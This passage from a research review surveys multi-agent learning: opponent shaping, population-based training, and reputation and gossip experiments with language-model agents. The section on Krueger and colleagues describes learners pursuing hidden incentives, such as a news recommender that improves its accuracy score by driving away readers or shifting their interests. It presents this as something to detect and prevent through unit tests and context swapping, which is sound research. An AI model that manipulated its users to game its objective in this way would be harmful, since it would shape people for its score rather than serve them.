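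Shaping would come closer to reputation if many co-players shared the same weights, because fighting one entrant would then deter all of them, including those that had never met the store. But without labels to identify individual stores, the entrants would still learn only about stores in general.

### Crediting actions for rewards in later episodes

Something similar happens inside many training programs, where a co-player plays several games in parallel and learns from all of them at once. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that this affects how a meta-learner should assign credit. If the co-player plays B games in parallel, an action in one of them contributes only about 1/B of its next update. But that update changes the co-player's behaviour in all B games. Their method, COALA-PG, therefore credits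 each action with

(1/B) × the remaining reward in the same game and episode + the average reward in later episodes across all B games.

It then adds up the contributions from the parallel games, because averaging them would make the small effect on the co-player's update vanish as B grows.

According to Meulemans and colleagues, the M-FOS update leaves out the factor 1/B on the current episode. They used B = 16, so M-FOS gave the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, while the same networks trained with M-FOS ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues had reached cooperation with M-FOS, but they calculated returns exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games. Including later episodes in the objective is therefore not enough to produce cooperation if the learning rule gives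 those episodes too little weight.

Each trial consisted of 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The program ignored the signals that mark the end of an episode, so a meta-learner's estimates of future reward included reward from later episodes. This mattered because the meta-learner's memory and a naive co-player's weights both survived each reset, so the value of the next episode depended on what happened in the one before. It would have had no effect if the resets had been complete.

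Against naive learners, the meta-learners defected little in the early episodes of a trial and exploited their co-players towards its end. The investment condition predicts this, since teaching a co-player to cooperate is worth less when few episodes remain.

Meta-learners learned to cooperate with one another when each partner in training had a 75% chance of being a naive learner, but they defected when the training pool contained only meta-learners. Agents were not told what kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's behaviour.

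Meulemans and colleagues explain the difference by two opposing pressures. A naive learner changes from one episode to the next, so a meta-learner playing against it can discover that its own actions affect the naive learner's later behaviour. This pushes the meta-learner away from constant defection and towards extortion. When two meta-learners play each other, each is much harder to shape because it updates its weights only after the trial. This pushes both from extortion towards cooperation.

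When a pool contains only meta-learners, no agent's weights change during a trial, so the weights hold no record of what happened in it. An agent could still respond to its memory of earlier episodes, but an agent that always defects doesn't. With q at zero, neither agent gains by cooperating first. Naive learners solve this problem because their learning rule makes them respond from the beginning. The fixed cooperators in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment had a similar role.

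The same explanation applies to LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked 20 ahead. Each agent simulates a co-player that starts with the real one's weights and then learns naively. After a few updates, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, which is also a LOLA agent. After 20, it has become an easily shaped learner unlike the real one, and each agent tries to extort it. Adding an ordinary gradient for playing against the real co-player improved the results.

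Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Clean Up on a 5-by-4 grid, where agents could freeze each other for five steps. Meta-learners trained with COALA-PG in a mixed pool shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less and earned more than agents trained with the other methods. Unlike the agents of McKee and colleagues, they had no built-in penalty for cleaning less than their partner, so they must have learned to cooperate because of how it affected their later rewards in the game.

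### Whether varied partners make a cross-episode objective unnecessary

All these methods need a training program that treats several episodes as a unit. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds, and each maximised its return from a single episode.

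Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents had recurrent networks that could remember the whole episode, but they received no information about whom they were facing.

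Learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two algorithms, a standard policy-gradient method and predictive policy improvement. The second trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward, then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour actions with better results.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to in-context learning, in which an agent adapts to what it has observed without changing its weights. They tested this explanation in stages:

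- They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify its opponent within an episode and move towards the best response.
- They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the first one adapted.
- Finally, they trained two of these exploiters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and later weight updates reinforced the change.

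An agent that adapts during an episode can replace the naive learner used in earlier methods. Its hidden state changes in response to its partner's behavior, as a naive learner's weights do, but during the episode rather than between episodes. The partner can therefore influence it and benefit before the reset.

The last stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm. The two exploiters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

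Cooperation also disappeared when Weis and colleagues left the fixed strategies out of the pool, and the learning agents ended in mutual defection. For the predictive agents, this comparison changed two things at once, because the researchers also replaced the games between fixed strategies in the initial training data with random moves. But the standard agents, which had no such initial training, defected as well.

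The other change was to tell each agent at the start of an episode whom it was facing, and this too ended in defection. This does not contradict the idea that recognition helps agents build reputations, because the agents were not given a record of their partner's conduct. An agent facing a fixed strategy was told the strategy, but all learning agents were identified by the same marker, regardless of how they had behaved before. An agent could therefore use one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners. It no longer had to adapt to an unknown partner, and its policy for learners developed among learners only, much as in a pool without fixed strategies.

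These results suggest that agents don't need an explicit cross-episode objective to cooperate within a long encounter. A 100-round episode gives them time to observe a partner, influence it and benefit from the change. Meulemans and colleagues' trials lasted 200 rounds in total, so Weis and colleagues in effect put a similar amount of interaction into a single episode. This only works if partners adapt before the episode ends, and a naive learner that updates its weights between episodes adapts too late.

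Weis and colleagues' agents rewarded and punished each other within one encounter, which is direct reciprocity rather than reputation that lasts across a reset. Their objective gives them no reason to accept a loss near the end of an episode so that a partner will treat them better in the next. An experimenter could test this by dividing each 100-round game into ten episodes of ten rounds, with the same partner and both agents' memories kept throughout. One group of agents would maximise the return of each episode and another the total over all ten. If only the second group accepted losses in the last rounds of an episode to gain more in the next, the cross-episode objective would explain the difference.

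## Population-based training and hidden incentives

Shaper and M-FOS count reward from several episodes because their designers wrote the objective that way. Training can also favour agents that give up present reward for later reward when no designer intended it. If a program trains many learners, copies those that do well and discards the rest, it will keep whatever behaviour helped the survivors, even if the learners' own updates did not count the benefits.

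Krueger and colleagues studied this effect in population-based training (PBT), which repeats four steps:

1. Several learners train in parallel for a number of steps, T, called the interval.
2. The program scores each learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. A copy includes both the weights and the hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning process such as the learning rate.
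4. It changes the hyperparameters of all learners slightly at random but leaves their weights alone.

The first step is the inner loop, and the other three make up the outer loop. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) describes meta-learning as any setup in which an outer loop adjusts something that affects training in the inner loop. A simple version adjusts only the hyperparameters. PBT also copies weights many times in a single training run, so it can select for a behaviour directly.

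### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Some ADS is welcome. A good collision alarm makes collisions rarer, even though this makes its warnings less accurate as predictions.

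An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it has had too little training.

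In the chain-store game, a return that counts only profits from the current town hides the store's incentive to fight entrants. If no price wars occur, an experimenter can't tell from that alone whether the training hid the incentive or the store failed to respond to it.

Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote that meta-learning could "create a hidden incentive". In their later, more exact terminology, the environment already contains the incentive and the outer loop of meta-learning reveals it.

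### A game against one's own past

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs 1/2 at the current step and adds 1 at the next. It is therefore worthwhile if

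γ × 1 > 1/2,

or γ > 1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. But Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner's updates count only the cost. They wanted it to defect, and a learner failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

The agent observes nothing, and a single number determines how likely it is to defect. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Agents almost always passed the test without an outer loop but often failed it with PBT, although the rewards and discount factor were the same.

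A second test used supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict given targets. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so predicting 0 for both gave the lowest expected error at each step. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly 0 at the next step. Raising that prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error. It also removes the next step's expected error on the other number, which equals that number's variance, so total error falls if the variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training passed this test too, and adding PBT again produced failures.

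### How selection can favour cooperation

Let p be the probability that an agent cooperates. If the same policy chose both the previous action and the current one, its average reward for the current step is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated before, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. This average increases with p, so more cooperative policies tend to score higher on a single step.

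The inner loop compares two actions taken after the same past, and in that comparison raising p lowers reward at a rate of 1/2. In the outer loop, which compares policies with different pasts, a higher p goes with more reward at the same rate. Whether p rises or falls depends on how strongly each loop affects the weights.

PBT scored agents on their reward in the last step of each interval. When an interval has several steps, this score includes the benefit of cooperating in the second-to-last step, but not the reward given up by cooperating in that step or earlier ones. Krueger and colleagues expected shorter intervals to produce more cooperation because the outer loop would have more opportunities to act, and their experiments confirmed this. Shorter intervals also leave the inner loop less time to push copied agents back towards defection.

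Larger populations also produced more cooperation. Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain exceptional cooperators, which PBT can then copy. A rough estimate based on their random starting values is that the most cooperative agent typically starts out cooperating about 82% of the time in a population of ten, 92% in a population of a hundred and 96% in a population of a thousand.

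PBT produced cooperation even with selection after every step (T = 1), when the score includes the immediate loss from cooperating but none of the later benefit. This happens because an agent's current policy is correlated with its previous action. For a policy that cooperates with probability p, defecting after cooperating scores 1/2 and cooperating after defecting scores −1. These outcomes are equally likely, at p(1−p) each, so they roughly cancel out. But a more cooperative policy is more likely to cooperate twice in a row, which scores 0 and has probability p², and less likely to defect twice in a row, which scores −1/2 and has probability (1−p)².

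Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that have no inner loop. All of them cooperate until A1 switches to defecting. After every step, the program overwrites the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. Their account covers the first two steps and then says that the cycle repeats, but applying the same rules further gives a different result:

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Selection after the step |
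|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | A1 overwrites A2 |
| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A2 overwrites A1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator overwrites A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator overwrites A1, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator overwrites A2 |
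| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator overwrites A2, with no effect |

Defection spreads to one more agent and then dies out, because a defector does well only at its first step in a place where an agent has just cooperated. From step 7 on, every agent cooperates and earns 0.

This explains how cooperation can persist but not how it could begin. If four agents defect and one starts cooperating, the cooperator scores −1 and PBT immediately replaces it with a copy of a defector. At the next step, the copy gets the highest score in the population, 1/2, because the agent it replaced cooperated. If PBT ran only every two steps, the cooperator would survive its first step and score 0 at the second, more than the defectors' −1/2, so PBT would copy it. In the actual test, cooperation didn't have to spread from a single agent, because the agents started with a wide range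 of policies.

### Two control experiments

Unlike ordinary training, PBT can favour policies that do well over a longer period and can respond to the correlation between an agent's policy and its past. Either property could matter, and Krueger and colleagues tested each with an algorithm that lacked the other.

The first control replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the payoffs. Over T steps, an agent that always cooperates loses T/2 compared with one that always defects, but gains only T − 1, because the benefit of its last cooperative act falls outside the interval. Its net gain is T/2 − 1, which is negative for one step, zero for two and positive for anything longer. The outer loop works like the explicit trial return of a meta-learner,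 with steps in place of episodes.

The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, and the agent took a random action one time in ten. The agent estimated the value of each action by averaging all the rewards it had received for that action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

Krueger and colleagues got this result by giving the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and starting the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without these changes, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can fail the test, but not that it usually would.

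In the runs with cooperation, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. When the estimate for defecting became slightly higher, the agent switched to defecting. It earned 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that, so the estimate for defecting soon fell back below the one for cooperating. By the formula above, an average reward of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time, which fits the observed rate of about 80% to 90%. The behaviour persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

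### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. The program creates as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the learner that takes its place gets the benefit of 1.

PBT compares learners with each other, so cooperating now hurts a learner twice, by lowering its own score and by raising a competitor's. In the five-agent example, a single defector among cooperators would keep moving into places where an agent had just cooperated, earning 1/2 each time. The learner following it would get −1 and be replaced first, so defection would spread.

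Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. It also worked for Q-learning, where no run ended with the agent mostly cooperating. The exception was PBT with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be partly due to chance, because such a small population can soon consist almost entirely of copies of a few agents, which leaves the outer loop few differences to select among.

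The method failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in the topic of the top article, and their loyalty to the service rose or fell depending on how much that article interested them. A population of 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks, and PBT selected the most accurate ones every ten steps.

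With population-based training (PBT), accuracy rose faster, and both the readership and readers' interests changed faster. Some change was inevitable, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. To tell whether PBT increased change beyond what better predictions alone would cause, it has to be compared with ordinary training at the same level of accuracy. In that comparison, PBT produced more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

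Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how much the readers changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues believe the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become increasingly different, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, copies can differ only in the last action, which affects a single reward.

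### What the tests suggest about reputation

The unit tests contain no second agent, so they involve no reputation, and any lesson about reputation is an inference. But an agent that cooperated gets 1 more at the next step than one that defected, much as if a partner had seen its behaviour and was now treating it better. In the terms of the investment condition, a cooperating agent gives up 1/2 now to gain 1 later, and q is 1 because the environment always responds. The agent lacks only the patience that the condition requires, and PBT can make up for that.

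A population of stores could work the same way. Suppose each store's own updates count only profit in the current town, but the program copies the stores with the highest total profit over every two towns. If entrants always respond to price wars, a store that fights in the first town earns 0 there and 5 in the second, while a store that shares both markets earns 2 in each. The program will then tend to copy stores that fight, although each store's own learning favours sharing. In Carlsmith's terms, selection makes the incentivized episode longer than the single town covered by the return.

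Selection can also make learners explicitly more patient if the discount factor is one of the hyperparameters PBT tunes. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which applied PBT to simulated football, the agents' discount factors rose during training, so their updates gave more weight to later rewards. But these rewards came from the same match, so a higher discount factor gave agents no reason to care about their reputation in the next one.

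The environment in the unit test responds to the agent's behaviour from the first step, but learning partners may not respond at all. An outer loop can make up for an agent's lack of patience, but if the partners don't respond, fighting brings no later benefit and selection would remove the stores that fight.

Context swapping resembles rotating partners, but in the unit test the trace of an action stays in the environment when the learner leaves. If stores moved to a new town after every encounter, and each town's entrants remembered only what the last store there did, a store that fought would benefit its successor. If entrants could instead look up the arriving store's record, the store would keep the benefit when it moved. Rotation therefore removes the incentive to build a reputation only when no record follows the agent.

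### When partners are also competitors

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners compete to be copied but never interact. Other training pools supply partners that don't compete to be copied, such as the fixed strategies Weis and colleagues used, which the program never scored or replaced. In multi-agent PBT, an agent's partners usually come from the same population it competes against, so an agent that helps its partner also helps a competitor.

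This matters most in small populations. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner b, and that two agents help each other once. Each gains b − 1. Compared with the average of the other N − 1 agents, however, each gains only

(b − 1) × (N − 2)/(N − 1).

When two agents gain equally by cooperating, neither gets ahead if they are the whole population. In a population of ten, each agent's score rises relative to the average of the other nine by 8/9 of its actual gain, and in a population of 50 it rises by almost the full gain. In a large population, a reputation for helping can therefore improve an agent's chance of being copied, provided that partners return the help.

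Two well-known uses of multi-agent PBT gave agents little opportunity to benefit from such a reputation. For each two-against-two football match, the program drew four agents at random from a population of 32 and didn't tell them whom they were playing with. The value of a position depends on how good the other players are, so the part of each agent that estimated future reward used a memory of the match to infer the other players' skill from their behaviour.

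*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes 30 agents that played capture the flag in teams of two. The program kept an Elo rating for each agent, like those of chess players, and mostly matched agents with similar ratings. An agent's rating therefore affected which agents it later played with and against. But the program assigned the four players to teams at random, so stronger teammates came with stronger opponents. The rating also measured skill at winning, not how an agent treated others.

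### Selecting motives and choosing partners

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested more directly how selection and matchmaking affect cooperation. They trained populations of 50 agents in versions of Clean Up and Harvest, with five players per game and episodes of 1,000 steps. Besides the game's rewards, most agents received an intrinsic reward from a small neural network, the reward network, which took as input the recent or expected rewards of all five players. An agent's ordinary learning changed its policy, but only the outer loop could change its reward network.

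The outer loop scored agents by a running average of their returns that gave each new episode a weight of 0.001. An episode's weight halved after about 690 more episodes. Selection therefore counted rewards across many episode resets, while the agents' own updates used ordinary returns with a discount of γ = 0.99 per step.

Wang and colleagues compared random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, which put agents with similar records of cooperation in the same game. In Clean Up, the record was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. The table gives the results for reward networks that used the players' recent rewards:

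| Matchmaking | Reward network | What decided which reward networks spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Not applicable | Total group reward of about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | Not applicable | Same as random matchmaking without a reward network |
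| Assortative | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players | The whole group's return | About as high as with assortative matchmaking |

The second row shows that selection over many episodes isn't enough. An agent that cleaned the river helped four random players, each of whom had only a 4 in 49 chance of being in its next game. Later partners had no record of the cleaning that would lead them to treat the agent better. A motive for cleaning therefore gave an agent little advantage in selection.

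Assortative matchmaking supplied a record of each agent's past cooperation. An agent that cleaned a lot in one episode was matched in the next with partners that had also cleaned a lot, so its own later returns could rise. This is close to a reputation that lasts across a reset, except that the matchmaking program, rather than the partners, responded to the record when it chose who would play together. The program also measured cooperation perfectly, and Wang and colleagues note that agents in such games can't normally observe an honest signal of this kind.

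The record was less convincing in Harvest, where the program ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's average. An agent would rank highly if it left apples to regrow, but also if it was bad at collecting them.

Assortative matchmaking did not help agents that lacked a reward network, even though PBT could copy the weights of a cooperative policy. One likely reason is that selections were far apart. After each copy, an agent had to wait at least four million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before it could evolve again, and in that time ordinary learning could make a cooperative policy selfish. Ordinary learning could not change a reward network, so a cooperative motive would survive until the next selection. In the tests of Krueger and colleagues, selection happened so often that it could preserve cooperative weights directly.

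With the shared reward network, the program drew one network from a separate population for each episode, gave it to all five players, and scored it by the group's total return. Each policy still competed on its own agent's return. A reward network that made everyone more helpful could then spread even if no agent benefited personally from helping. Because the program redrew both players and reward networks every episode, this worked without stable groups and without agents recognizing their partners.

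In Clean Up, the best shared networks seem to have rewarded agents directly when other players earned rewards. Like the agents of McKee and colleagues, these agents had a built-in motive to clean, so their cooperation isn't evidence that they were building reputations. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the method among those in which preferences modify the game's rewards. Wang and colleagues mention making agents identifiable across episodes as a possible next step, which would let partners themselves respond to an agent's record.

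### Whose reputation a copy inherits

Unlike training in which each agent keeps its own weights, PBT can assign an agent's name to a different policy. Suppose entrants know store 7 as a store that always fights, and the program overwrites its weights with those of store 3, which always shares. Store 7 could keep its reputation for fighting, or the program could replace it with store 3's reputation for sharing.

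In the five-agent example, each slot keeps its history when the program copies a new agent into it. When the program copies the defector A1 over A2, the copy earns 1/2 at its first step by exploiting the good reputation that the old A2 built by cooperating. When a cooperator later overwrites a defector, it gets −1 because it inherits the defector's bad reputation. Neither effect would occur if the history moved with the copied weights.

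The football program, at least in its published pseudocode, also keeps the Elo rating with the slot. When an agent is overwritten, it receives the better agent's weights and, on average, half of that agent's hyperparameters, but its rating stays the same. The program replaces an agent when its predicted chance of beating the chosen rival falls below 0.47, which corresponds to a rating about 21 points lower than the rival's. The copy therefore starts at least 21 points behind an identical network. Each match changes ratings very little, and in one-against-one matches between roughly equal players, closing half the gap would take about 4,800 matches. The players never see these ratings, so the only consequence is that the copy's rating is too low for a while.

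When partners do act on a record, it is less reliable if it stays with the slot after the policy changes. If a fifth of the slots change policies at each selection, regardless of their records, only about half the names (0.8³ = 0.51) still refer to the same policy after three selections. Entrants would then have good reason to give old price wars less weight, which lowers q. A price war could also threaten the store's own survival, because it lowers profit at once. If selection comes before any entrant has stayed away, the program may replace the store with a copy of a competitor, which would then get the benefit.

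If an agent's record follows its weights when they are copied, a good reputation becomes more valuable because every copy starts with it. Partners can rely on that reputation at first, since the copy behaves exactly like the original. Later the two may behave differently, because each keeps learning with slightly different settings. The program then needs a rule for whether they still share a record. Cheating by either one damages both reputations if they do, but only the cheater's if they don't.

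A programmer can move a public record by copying it along with the weights, but partners' memories are harder to move. If an entrant's network has learned to avoid a store with a particular colour or name, it will avoid whatever policy uses that colour or name next. To make the reputation follow the weights, the program would also have to give the copy the original's colour or name.

A waiting period after copying reduces the problem if it is much longer than the period the record covers. Wang and colleagues' measure of cleaning covered only the last episode, and a copied agent played at least 4,000 episodes before it could be replaced again, so it had a record of its own after the first of them. The five-agent example has no waiting period, and at step 4 the newly copied cooperator immediately has the lowest score. It remains a cooperator only because the highest scorer then is also a cooperator.

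## Language-model agents with and without memory

Most of the agents described so far started out with no information about reputation and had to learn about it from the rewards in their games. A language model starts reinforcement learning with much more information, because during pretraining it has already learned to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous quantity of human writing, including customer reviews, novels and game theory textbooks. A single document can describe a favour, the neighbours who heard about it and what they did in return years later. A model that learns to predict such documents can pick up the connection between doing a favour and benefiting later, even if its own rewards never extend past a reset.

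*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable from the question of whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation "from gradients alone". Episode resets bear on the second question because they may prevent reinforcement learning from teaching an agent to build a reputation. However, a language model may already act to build a reputation when reinforcement learning begins.

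Three things can therefore vary separately:

- **What training rewards.** Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that the usual fine-tuning methods treat each response as an independent episode with an immediate reward.
- **What the model already does.** It may have habits from human text that never earned it any reward.
- **What its deployment lets it remember.** Some software shows the model only the current conversation, and some also gives it notes on past dealings with named partners.

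Most experiments on language models and reputation keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt, which can include memories of earlier encounters. Any change in behaviour therefore relies on abilities the model already had.

### Changing the chance of another round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability given in the prompt.

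Suppose the partner cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, always cooperating earns 30 points on average and always defecting earns 14 (ignoring the tournament's cap of 30 rounds). If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3. The two are equal at 50%. The models cooperated in the following shares of their moves:

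| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the calculation predicts, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most, at 96%, when there was least reason to. The 96% is uncertain, partly because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. They also replaced weak strategies with copies of stronger ones between phases, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases, so the figure comes from only about 120 moves.

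The models saw only the history of the current match, so they could reward and punish a partner but could not carry a reputation into the next one. The experiment shows that a sentence in the prompt can have some of the same effect as the discount factor in reinforcement learning. Gemini became less cooperative when the prompt described a shorter future, with no change to its weights.

### A donor game across generations

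In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave agents a record of how their partners had treated others. Twelve copies of the same model played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each pair, the donor chose how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the partner in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back.

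The program then kept the six agents with the most resources and added six new ones, whose prompts included the survivors' strategies as advice. It repeated this for ten generations. Only text passed from one generation to the next, and the record of donations started empty in every game.

The models' existing tendencies are clearest in the first generation, whose agents had no advice and no experience of the game. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent planned to give 40% of its resources at first and then the average of the donations it could see in the record. A GPT-4o agent planned to give more to recipients that had given over half. Unlike Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners, these agents didn't have to learn by trial and error that a partner's record might matter. However, developers had already fine-tuned both models, so pretraining may not be the only source of this tendency. Testing a model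 before and after fine-tuning would help to settle this.

Over later generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then collapsed. First-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one.

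With a shorter record, in which donors could see only one round back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did it in 0.06% and ended up somewhat richer than without the option.

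It is unclear how much selection contributed to these trends. A new Claude agent might write a strategy more generous than the advice it received, regardless of which agents had survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different game with a neutral condition, in which strategies pass between generations without selection.

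### Adding gossip while keeping the weights fixed

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a record. Its agents also played a donation game in which no pair met twice, and the prompt told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In one condition, only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also posted a public message about the donor. Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation can be an equilibrium with these public messages if γ ≥ c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient, which is the same as the investment condition for a fully responsive audience.

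The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no fixed end and γ was 0.99. The chat and reasoning categories are Zhu and colleagues'.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
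| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

The scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, although the game was described as endless. The reasoning models' behavior still depended on the description. When the game had a known last round, they mostly did not help, even with gossip, as backward induction predicts, while some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also generally helped more when the stated discount factor was higher.

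Gossip alone does not guarantee cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. The Q-learners mostly got stuck in that equilibrium, but language models seem to expect from the start that others will respond to a reputation. They also share a language for praise and blame, and cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without saying which was good. After the researchers explained the code, several models still did worse than with written gossip.

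The prompts may have encouraged some of this behaviour, because agents had to choose among five tones of gossip, from praise to harsh criticism. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) is more direct, telling each agent to evaluate its satisfaction with a partner after every interaction and decide whether to gossip. Such an experiment can test whether a reputation system works, but not whether agents would track reputations without being told to.

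*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, and all six always defected when they played a game only once. It then tried four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players the records of new partners, letting players delegate their choice to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments. Mediators and contracts got the models to cooperate more reliably than repetition or records did. Cooperation based on repetition deteriorated sharply when the co-players varied.

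*The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that giving agents more memory erodes their cooperative intent, and it cites earlier research in which models often became unforgiving after a partner defected. An agent that remembers every defection may never let a partner rebuild its reputation.

### Reputations that last from one game to the next

The record in the donor games covered a single game, but Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let agents remember each other across games. Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games of Avalon, in which a hidden "evil" minority tries to sabotage missions and a leader proposes who goes on each one. The agents kept their names but received new roles in each game. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about the other players, and the program added these notes to later prompts.

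Ellawela counted the positive words in the notes up to game 20. In the remaining games, the two best-regarded players went on 46% more missions than the two worst-regarded. Excluding cases where leaders picked themselves, the gap was 38%. All five agents had the same weights, so differences in how they treated one another had to come from factors such as names, turn order, roles and memories.

This suggests that agents acted on the notes, but the comparison covers only four players in one series of games. The notes also recorded the players' past roles, so a reputation could partly reflect luck. Swapping the names in the notes halfway through would show whether the notes caused the difference. The design of *SODE* (2026) is another useful control. Its agents see how often others cooperated in earlier episodes but not who cooperated, so they have memory but no individual can build a reputation.

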